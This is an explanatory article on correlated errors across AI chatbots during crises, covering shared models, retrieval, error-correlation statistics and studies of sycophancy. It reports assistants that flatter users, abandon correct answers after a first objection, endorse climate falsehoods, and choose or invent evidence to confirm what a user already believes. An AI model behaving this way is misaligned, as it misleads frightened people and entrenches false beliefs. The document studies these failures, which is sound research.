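# Correlated AI assistant failures during shared crises

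## What is a correlated assistant failure?

An AI assistant is a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, that answers questions from the public using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. When something alarming happens, many people turn to these assistants at about the same time. Suppose a chemical plant catches fire outside a large city at six in the evening. By seven, thousands of residents have asked whether the smoke is poisonous, whether they should leave, and whether the authorities are hiding the number of dead, as a neighbour has just claimed in a group chat. The wording varies, but the questions are nearly the same and only a handful of systems answer them.

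A correlated assistant failure occurs when many users receive wrong or harmful answers at the same time for a shared reason, called the common cause. When one resident gets a wrong answer by chance, the people around her probably have the right one and can correct her, but they can't if they all got the same wrong answer. Agreement between answers is not a failure in itself, since a million people who receive the same correct evacuation advice are better off for it.

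### How an assistant produces an answer

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, much of it from the public internet. They then have people rate sample answers and tune the model towards the kind of answer that raters prefer. When a question comes in, many assistants also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or social media posts and gives the results to the model to use in its answer.

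Tuning on ratings makes assistants more helpful and polite. But raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them, so tuning can also teach assistants to agree with or validate users at the expense of accuracy. This tendency is called accommodation, or sycophancy, and it can leave users more certain of what they already believed.

The model writes its answer one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random, choosing more likely pieces more often. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Researchers turn it down when they want repeatable output, as Spiro (2026) did in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* when asking three companies' models to forecast events.

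Because of this random draw, two people can put the same question to the same model and get different answers, so they won't necessarily get the same error. If the model is very likely to give a true answer, only a few users will get a false one. But nearly everyone will get the same error, with little variation except in wording, if the model is very likely to give a particular false answer.

### Four common causes

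The simplest common cause is a shared model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reliance on a few models as a source of single points of failure, because a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Public use is concentrated. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a February 2026 survey by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Gemini. Grok and Claude are each used by about one in ten or fewer.

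Similar training can produce the same effect across companies. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), separately built models often share the same basic architecture, overlapping training data such as the web archive Common Crawl, and similar tuning on human feedback. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment from long before chatbots, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied programs that different people had written independently to one specification. The hope was that a second program would catch the first one's mistakes, but the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Switching from one company's assistant to another's may therefore give less protection than it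 seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from measurements that using several different models is "not a panacea".

Retrieval can also cause correlated failures, even among assistants built on quite different models. Little reliable text is available in the first hour of a crisis, so if a mistaken report is at the top of the search results, these assistants may all draw on it. The resulting errors can appear within minutes, but they can also disappear quickly, because correcting the page changes the next answer without any retraining.

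The last common cause is the users' questions. People who share a fear ask questions that lean the same way. If nobody is hiding anything, "Why are they hiding the deaths at the plant?" contains a false premise, an untrue assumption built into the question. An assistant that accommodates the premise may explain the cover-up instead of denying it. Thousands of residents could then receive the same falsehood from unrelated models that retrieved nothing in common. When the public is split into camps, as in a disputed election, the two sides ask questions that lean in opposite directions, and accommodating assistants would repeat one error to one side and the opposite error to the other.

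### What correlation does to the numbers

Suppose a million people each ask an assistant one question about the fire, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 10,000 people get a wrong answer. That number varies little by chance, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100. If the error is fully shared, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 1% chance that everybody does. The average over many crises is 10,000 in both cases.

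An error rate of 1% is compatible with either case, and with a good deal in between.

| How the 1% arises | Error correlation | Usual outcome | Bad outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question carries a 1% chance of error for each user | 0 | About 10,000 wrong answers | About 10,300 | 10,000 |
| Two questions in 100 go wrong for half of users, the rest for nobody | About 0.5 | None | 500,000, twice in 100 crises | 10,000 |
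| One question in 100 goes wrong for every user | 1 | None | 1,000,000, once in 100 crises | 10,000 |

The error correlation, r, measures how strongly two sources tend to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction, and its maximum is 1. Here the two sources are the answers that two users receive. Their r is the variance in the chance of error from one question to the next, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average error rate. In the middle row, r is 0.0049 / 0.0099, or about 0.5. The three rows would look the same on a benchmark that reports only average accuracy.

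When there are many users, even a weak correlation between errors makes the number of wrong answers vary much more. For N users, if the errors of any two have correlation r, the variance is 1 + (N − 1)r times what it would be if errors were independent. With a million users and an r of 0.01, the standard deviation rises from about 100 to about 10,000, which is also the average number of wrong answers.

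The same expression shows how much a person gains by consulting more sources. Take N sources whose errors have the same variance, s², and let every pair have error correlation r. The average of all N estimates has an error variance of s²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. The average of M fully independent sources has an error variance of s²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of sources:

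M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

A thousand sources count as a thousand independent ones if r is 0, and as only one if r is 1. At r = 0.1 they count as 1,000 / 100.9, or about ten, and adding more hardly helps because M can never exceed 1/r. The framework in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents trading in simulated markets, similarly predicts that the shared part of the risk persists however many agents take part. For a resident who checks one assistant's answer against another's, N is 2, and at r = 0.5 the two answers count as about one and a third.

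The formula is an idealisation, since real pairs of sources are not equally correlated and most people do not average what they read. Assistants should also be compared with the sources they displace, whose errors are correlated too. Spiro cites a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so by the formula even an unlimited crowd of them is equivalent to only three to ten independent forecasters. People who all watch the same evening news also make correlated errors. Assistants make matters worse if their errors are more correlated than those of the sources they displace, and the correlations that researchers have measured between assistants are high by human standards.

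### How many people ask assistants

The number of people who use assistants sets an upper limit on the harm. ChatGPT alone has more than 1 billion weekly active users, according to OpenAI's August 2026 announcement *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. The company has since reported 1.2 billion, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that one person with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once.

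Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 51% of survey respondents across six countries now use AI weekly. In the past week, 38% had used it to get information, up from 11% in 2024, but only 9% had used it for news. Across nine countries, 72% of people who used AI for news trusted the answers.

A separate, larger survey, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), found similar results. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year and reached 17% in the youngest age group, but only 1% of respondents call a chatbot their main source of news. In the United States, 15% of adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, according to Pew figures in the newsletter Plainspoke (2026). *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 57% of those who ever get news this way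 see information they think is inaccurate at least sometimes. Fewer people use chatbots for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported in October that 8% of US adults were using them for information about the midterms.

The most relevant figure for the first hour of a crisis is much smaller. In December 2025, Pew asked US adults where they typically go first to learn more about breaking news, and 1% named AI chatbots. *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that 36% go to their preferred news organisation, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media. One per cent of US adults is still more than two million people, but far short of the whole population asking one assistant.

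Many search engines now show an AI-written summary above their results, so a person who would never open a chatbot can still read a model's answer. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. Google, however, turns its summaries off for certain news queries, particularly on breaking stories, and shows links to news reports instead. In the Reuters Institute's example searches about the Iran war, queries directly about the latest news brought up no summary, but more contextual questions did.

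So residents of the burning city would mostly hear of the fire from a news site, a search page or a friend. Assistants matter more for the questions people ask next. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of those who use chatbots for news ask them follow-up questions, and 33% ask them to judge whether a source is reliable. If an assistant wrongly confirms a rumour at that stage, it misleads a user who was trying to check it.

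### Panic, rumour and radicalisation

Spiro sets out three conditions for shared AI errors to damage human judgement: the models must err systematically, their errors must correlate across models, and people must come to believe them. Evidence for the first two is much easier to collect, because a researcher can question a model thousands of times in an afternoon. Spiro looked for the third among experienced forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus and found no clear influence, but the test was too small to rule one out.

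People who worry about assistants in a crisis usually have one of three harms in mind, and each needs its own evidence. One is panic, in which many people act on fear in ways that add to the danger, for example by jamming an evacuation route they did not need to take or emptying pharmacies of a drug that does not help. Panic would show up within hours in traffic counts, cash withdrawals, purchases and calls to emergency lines. To blame assistants, an investigator would have to show that people who received the wrong answer acted differently from similar people who did not. A screenshot of an alarming reply is a reason to look for panic, but it does not show that any occurred.

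A rumour is an unverified claim that spreads, and here it means a false claim that assistants repeat. Researchers can easily get part of the evidence by asking several assistants the same question many times, in the words that frightened people really use, and counting how often the assistants state the claim as fact. They would also need to measure what users believe before and after reading the answer, and whether users pass the claim on. A fair test would include a comparison group that used a search engine or social media instead, since those users encounter rumours too.

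Radicalisation is slower. It is a lasting shift towards extreme views or acceptance of violence, so no single conversation can demonstrate it. Good evidence would come from randomly assigning people to use an accommodating assistant, a less accommodating one or none, then measuring their views again weeks later. Cases where an attacker had talked to a chatbot beforehand are much weaker evidence, because people already drawn to violence may seek out one that agrees with them.

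## Do different assistants make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies give the same wrong answers much more often than they would if their errors were independent. Researchers have found this on exam questions, legal questions, rough estimates and forecasts. They disagree about how much of the overlap comes from similarities between the models and how much from some questions being hard for all models. None of their tests used breaking news, so applying the results to a crisis takes some inference.

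### Algorithmic monoculture

The idea behind this research comes from work on hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They showed that sharing an algorithm can do more harm than good even in normal times. The usual worry, which came from farming, was that the harm would follow a shock, as when a field planted with a single variety does well until one disease kills all of it.

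Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each want to hire one candidate. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use a more accurate ranking from a vendor that gives every customer the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the vendor's list, the second firm gets that list's next choice, and a mistake in the list can make both hires worse. Its own evaluator would have given the second firm an independent ranking. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there are levels of vendor accuracy at which each firm does better using the list whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

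This result applies only partly to assistants, because firms compete for the same candidate, while two residents who ask whether smoke is poisonous can both get the right answer. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare. The older worry about shocks is more relevant to a crisis.

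Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the definition to cover systems that are only similar, for example because their developers used the same training data. They divided the rate at which every system failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Building on the same underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it. Systems that share components therefore don't always make the same errors, and the only way to find out whether they do is to measure it.

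### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested this on a large scale. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford benchmark. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random, and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with 13%. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

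On Hugging Face, having the same developer raised two models' rate of agreement by about 7 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by about 8. On Helm, having the same developer raised it by only 2. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. Better models therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. The researchers could not explain why a Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. No public information links the two.

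A majority vote is unlikely to correct a mistake that most models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user would have had no way of knowing which one.

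Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Chen would have expected 2.3% based on the correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The gap still matters here because most studies report only correlations between pairs, which can understate how often all models are wrong at once.

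### Forecasts

Exam questions have known answers, which may have been in a model's training data. Forecasting is closer to a crisis in one respect, because the model has to answer before anyone knows the outcome.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose outcomes became known between 2019 and 2025. The error is that probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and each had a correlation of about 0.75 with Gemini's, for a mean of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of sources, three models with this correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. All three overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but the mean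 correlation was 0.78 after removing 154 questions suspected of this.

Spiro compares this correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between human forecasters and concludes that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the human range comes from earlier research rather than from people answering these 568 questions, and because some of the correlation comes from the events themselves. Suppose two strangers each give an event a probability of about 50%. Both forecasts will be about 50 percentage points too low if it happens and about 50 too high if it doesn't. Over many such events, their errors will correlate almost perfectly, though neither person has influenced the other. A correlation of 0.77 means that a second model's forecast adds little to the first, but it can't show by itself that the models reason alike.

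The makers of the three models have also since replaced them. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a model they had tuned for forecasting. The test used 113 Metaculus questions, with background material collected in advance for each. GPT-5, Gemini and Kimi made similar forecasts, while Grok's differed more. When the researchers looked for the best combination of five forecasts, leaving out Grok lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, although Grok was only third in accuracy. GPT-5 and Gemini were almost interchangeable. Some, but not all, of these newer models therefore still make similar forecasts.

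Spiro tested whether human forecasters pick up the models' errors, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models later gave, but they also moved towards the truth. After Spiro allowed for that, the remaining movement towards the models' forecasts was small and not statistically significant. The test had only 23% power, so it would miss a real effect of the observed size about three times in four. Metaculus forecasters are also unlikely to be misled by the models, since their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any model's, and the result is little evidence of how a frightened person with no record of forecasting would respond.

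Spiro's last study compared the topics on which people and models went wrong. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters already overestimated roughly the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. With only five topics, and 60 questions in the later period, the drop could easily be due to chance. If the earlier resemblance is real, the models learned their errors from people, and an assistant is most likely to confirm a mistake its users were already inclined to make.

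### Copies of one model

Two people who both use ChatGPT are in effect consulting two copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such copies differ. In the study, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, bet play money on which of two answers to a question was true. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, and using forty copies did not help.

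When the researchers ran copies of the same model separately, so that none saw a market price, the correlation between them still averaged 0.68 across four small models, so imitation within the market wasn't the main cause. Between different models, the correlation was 0.40. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports higher correlations for rough numerical estimates, 0.91 between repeated answers from one model and 0.59 between answers from different models.

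Begin and colleagues attribute the correlation between copies of a model largely to preference tuning, which trains the model on human ratings. They compared versions of an open model, Tulu 3, from just before and just after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger. Tuning likely concentrates probability on the preferred kind of answer, so random sampling produces less variation. Raising the temperature setting from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation in the Llama model from 0.85 to 0.54, with little loss of accuracy. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) had already suspected, in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, that tuning narrows what models write. They had found that models wrote overwhelmingly positive reviews even of books that had divided human readers.

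This is good evidence about small models answering two-option questions, but not evidence that tuning makes different companies' assistants resemble one another, because the before-and-after comparison was always between copies of the same model. Tuning also raised the larger Tulu model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so users would have received fewer wrong answers, though more of those wrong answers would have come at the same time.

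### Hard questions as an alternative explanation

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that models can agree "too much" only relative to an expected level of agreement. Many studies calculate that level from the models' accuracy alone. But if some questions are harder than others, models will fail together on the hard ones even if they have nothing else in common.

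Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 questions, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. Each gets 5% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones wrong, and their errors are independent within each group.

| Questions | Number | Each assistant wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 40 | 2 |
| Hard | 200 | 160 | 128 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 130 |

An analyst who knows only that each assistant is wrong on 20% of the 1,000 questions would expect both to be wrong on 20% × 20% of them, or 40. Both are actually wrong on 130, and their error correlation is 0.56. Allowing for question difficulty gives an expected count of exactly 130, but an analyst who ignored difficulty could easily conclude that the assistants are near-copies.

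Tempting wrong answers have the same effect. Suppose that 75% of assistants that err choose one of three wrong options, and 12.5% choose each of the other two. When two assistants both err, and choose independently, they will pick the same wrong option 59% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found almost exactly the same average on Helm.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face data with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some turned slightly negative. But the method infers difficulty from the models' own failures, so if all the models are alike, a shared mistake makes the question look hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, for example, the correlations between them almost vanished, then reappeared as they added other companies'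 models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any agreement.

Some shared structure remains on Hugging Face, where the models form two clusters that follow who built them rather than how accurate they are or what subjects they are good at. On Helm, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether shared errors came from similar models or hard questions. The effect of preference tuning also remains, because the questions were the same before and after tuning. Spiro's 0.77 is the most open to doubt because it does not separate habits the models share from the unpredictability of events. However, the models' shared lean towards "yes" does not depend on any baseline for agreement.

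In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the difficulty of questions without relying on the models' answers. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labelled. The nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes. Kohli then grouped the pairs by how much the people had disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent voters, or 13.5% with a finer grouping. Kohli estimated that human panels counted as 4.0 to 5.8 votes, though this comparison favours people somewhat because the correct label was the one most of them had chosen. Sentences that people find easy may also still be hard for a model. Even so, the study is the best evidence that difficulty doesn't fully explain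 why models make the same mistakes.

The dispute over why assistants make the same mistakes makes no difference to someone who receives a wrong answer, but it matters for choosing a remedy. If the models are too alike, developers could make them more varied, but if the question is hard for every source, an assistant does better to admit that it doesn't know.

### What a second assistant is worth

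Suppose a resident asks two assistants whether a claim is true, and each is wrong 10% of the time. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If both have error rate p and their errors have correlation r, they both accept it with probability p² + r × p(1 − p). The formula also applies to any other question with two possible answers. The table uses the rounded correlations from Begin and colleagues' tests.

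| Second opinion | Error correlation | Both wrong | First assistant's errors that the second contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent source | 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| A different model | 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| The same model again | 0.7 | 7.3% | 27% |

Asking a different assistant would thus expose about half of the first one's errors, twice as many as asking the same one again. The resident still wouldn't know which of the two is right, so disagreement is mainly a reason to look for an official source. Agreement is only weak reassurance. In Kohli's test, all nine models agreed on 319 pairs of sentences and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

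Switching to another assistant helps less than comparing two. If the new one is no more accurate, the resident will be wrong just as often, though not always on the same questions. Improving accuracy also helps more than adding variety. In the example, halving both error rates cuts the chance that both are wrong from 4.6% to 2.2%, while lowering the correlation from 0.4 to 0.3 cuts it only to 3.7%. Gorbett and colleagues also found little benefit from variety among 15 open models, whose judgements they read from internal activity instead of written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, that rate rose slightly.

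All these figures could be quite different in the first hours of a crisis. Forecasting tests show which way models lean when evidence is thin, and a shared lean towards "yes" could mislead people if millions were asking whether a war will spread. But Spiro's models answered a neutral question using a short background text, without searching the web. Someone asking about a fire wants to know what has already happened, and if two assistants use the same search results, their errors could be more correlated than in any of these tests. Their errors could also be less correlated if one searches news sites and the other searches social media, or if one declines to answer. Frightened users also ask leading questions, which none of these tests included.

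## How does agreeing with users change what they believe?

An assistant that agrees with its users tends to make them more confident, whether or not they are right. Two mathematical models show how this can happen even to people who reason perfectly, and experiments have found the same effect in real users. But agreeable advice can also make people's views less extreme, perhaps because it still contains information that is new to them.

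### Why tuning rewards agreement

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found that assistants changed their answers when users signalled disagreement. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) cite that work when they attribute this tendency partly to tuning on human ratings.

Even a slight preference among raters for answers that agree with the user can make an assistant much more likely to agree. In the standard method, developers show raters pairs of answers and train a second model to predict which one they will prefer. They then tune the assistant towards answers with high predicted ratings, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. If raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability q, ideal tuning multiplies the odds of A over B by (q/(1 − q))^(1/β). Suppose raters pick an agreeable answer over an equally well-written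 correction 55% of the time, and β is 0.1. Tuning then multiplies the odds of agreeing by (0.55/0.45)^10, or about 7.4. A model that agreed with mistaken users 10% of the time before tuning would do so about 45% of the time afterwards.

Training a model to sound friendly has a similar effect. Lujain Ibrahim and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute led a team that trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. According to Cherwell's *Oxford study warns ‘friendly’ AI chatbots are more likely to mislead users* (2026), the warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and were far more likely to agree with users who were wrong.

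How often models appear to accommodate users depends on what researchers count. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues in which models gave in to users in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases, but swapped a right answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. In another 2025 test, by Wang and colleagues, users simply stated a wrong answer as their opinion. Seven families of models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

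### What happens when users object

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a test of more recent models, covering up to 33 models, 13 languages and 656 questions on climate policy (Das, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, 2026). The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). Even the best models were right only 71% to 77% of the time when asked whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, which is closer to what people ask about a rumour. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili.

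The researchers then took correct answers from 15 of the models and objected to them. They first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise, and finally offered made-up evidence. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and about eight in ten of the changes came after the first objection. Some models eventually endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

Every model changed some correct answers under pressure, but roughly two-thirds of the correct answers stayed the same throughout. The timing of the changes is more worrying than their number, because if eight in ten came at the first objection, simple disagreement was enough to lower accuracy by about 25 to 28 points. Many frightened people who have heard a rumour from a neighbour will object once, even though few would invent a scientific study to support their objection.

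It is unclear how well these results describe the assistants that most people use. Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the UNESCO report names only two of the 15 models and gives no separate results for any of them. Illingworth ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with 27 conversations about three false climate claims. No assistant gave way at the first objection, whereas a one-in-four chance of doing so would have produced about seven such cases. Claude and Gemini began every reply by saying that the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. The test is too small to give reliable rates, but it suggests that some current products resist a first objection better than the UNESCO figures imply.

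An assistant can stop calling a claim false without endorsing it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) sorts replies to an objection by whether the model keeps its own position, defers to an outside expert or source, or yields to the user. If a resident insists that the smoke is harmless, referring her to the health agency is much safer than agreeing with her.

Giving an assistant good evidence does not remove the problem. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested 19 models that were given evidence about a climate claim while the user disputed it. The objections caused failures that did not appear when the user was neutral. An assistant could therefore retrieve the right page and still give the wrong answer.

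Chatbots can adapt their answers to a user's beliefs even when the user hasn't objected to anything. In December 2025 the campaign group Global Witness tested chatbots with invented users who held different beliefs. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) reports that Grok gave false information and climate conspiracy theories to a user who seemed hostile to science. Meta AI made similar recommendations to both kinds of user, according to Common Dreams (2025), while ChatGPT shared some misleading claims but added a warning when it recommended climate sceptics. Products therefore vary a good deal in how much they accommodate users' beliefs.

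### Confidence without evidence

An assistant can mislead people without stating anything false if it chooses examples that fit what they already think. Batista and Griffiths describe this as a sampling problem. In their model, a user has seen some evidence, d₀, and believes each possible explanation to some degree. She picks one explanation, h*, with a probability equal to her belief in it, and mentions it to the assistant. An unbiased assistant ignores h* and gives her an example drawn from the world as it is. If she updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence, enough of these examples will lead her to the explanation that best fits the world.

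A sycophantic assistant instead chooses its example as if h*, the explanation the user named, were true. The user treats the example as independent evidence and becomes more confident in h*, although she would have received a different example if she had named a different explanation.

Suppose a resident tells the assistant she thinks there is a 30% chance that the authorities are hiding deaths at the burning plant. The assistant replies with three pieces of information, each twice as likely to turn up if there is a cover-up as if there isn't. If she treats them as a fair sample, her belief rises to 46%, then 63%, then 77%. But she has learned nothing about whether there is a cover-up, because the assistant picked the information to match her suspicion.

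Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief across many such users does not move. Users name each explanation with a probability equal to their belief in it, so the assistant's examples support each explanation as often as users would expect. If 100 residents start with the same 30% suspicion of a cover-up, about 30 of them name the cover-up and 70 name the innocent explanation. After enough agreeable conversations, about 30 are almost certain there is a cover-up and about 70 are almost certain there isn't.

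In this model, agreement alone does not shift a population towards a rumour, but 30 of the 100 people who started out doubtful may become sure enough to act. Agreement also makes the starting evidence matter more. If a false early report had made everyone 70% suspicious, about 70 of the 100 would end up certain of a cover-up, and further conversation with the assistant would not correct them.

The researchers tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. A natural first guess is narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. The groups differed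 in how the chatbot chose that sequence.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used ordinary GPT-5.1 became slightly more confident and hardly ever found the rule. Those who saw random sequences found it five times as often. Their confidence fell sharply, which was reasonable because seven in ten of them were still wrong.

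In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise participants' thinking but not which sequences to show, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. That is no worse than with ordinary GPT-5.1, so the choice of examples may matter more than flattery. Each group had only about 100 people, so small differences in success rates mean little, and the gap between the group that saw fitting sequences and the group that saw contradicting ones was not statistically significant. The differences in confidence were much clearer. The puzzle was also abstract, and nothing depended on the answer. Someone worried about poisonous smoke has more reason to check elsewhere, but also a stronger fear for the assistant to confirm.

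### How a perfect reasoner can be misled

Batista and Griffiths's user does not suspect that the assistant is biased. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a more suspicious user would be safe. They simulated conversations about a question with two possible answers, one true and one false. The user starts at 50%, and each round has four steps:

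1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The assistant privately receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer.
3. The assistant reports one piece. With probability π it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
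4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99% confident in the false answer. Each report changes the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so a trusting user reaches that confidence once she has heard 12 more reports for the false answer than for the true one.

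Spirals almost never happened when the assistant was impartial (π = 0). They were significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 they occurred in half of all conversations. At π = 1 the assistant's reports contained no information about the world, and the opinion the user happened to state first determined what she ended up believing. An assistant that made up claims at random, regardless of what the user thought, caused fewer spirals at every level of π above zero, so agreeing with the user did harm beyond that of the false claims themselves.

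As one remedy, the researchers stopped the assistant from inventing evidence, so that it could only choose which true piece to report. Spirals became less common, but they still increased with π. In the model, a user who is convinced of the false answer will nearly always state it. If the assistant has two true pieces to choose from, at least one will support her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), whereas an impartial assistant would report such a piece only 40% of the time. With five pieces, at least one would support her 92% of the time. Early in a crisis there are many conflicting reports, so an agreeable assistant that searches the web will usually find a real one to cite.

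The other remedy was to warn the user that the assistant might be sycophantic, so she estimated π from its replies and discounted them accordingly. Spirals became much rarer at every level of π, though they stayed significantly above the impartial baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Spirals declined from 0.6 upwards because constant agreement is easy to notice.

The benefits of the two remedies were not additive. When a warned user talked to an assistant that could report only true evidence, spirals still occurred significantly more often than at baseline at π = 0.2 and above. For such a user, this assistant was more dangerous than one that invented evidence, probably because a biased selection of true reports is harder to detect.

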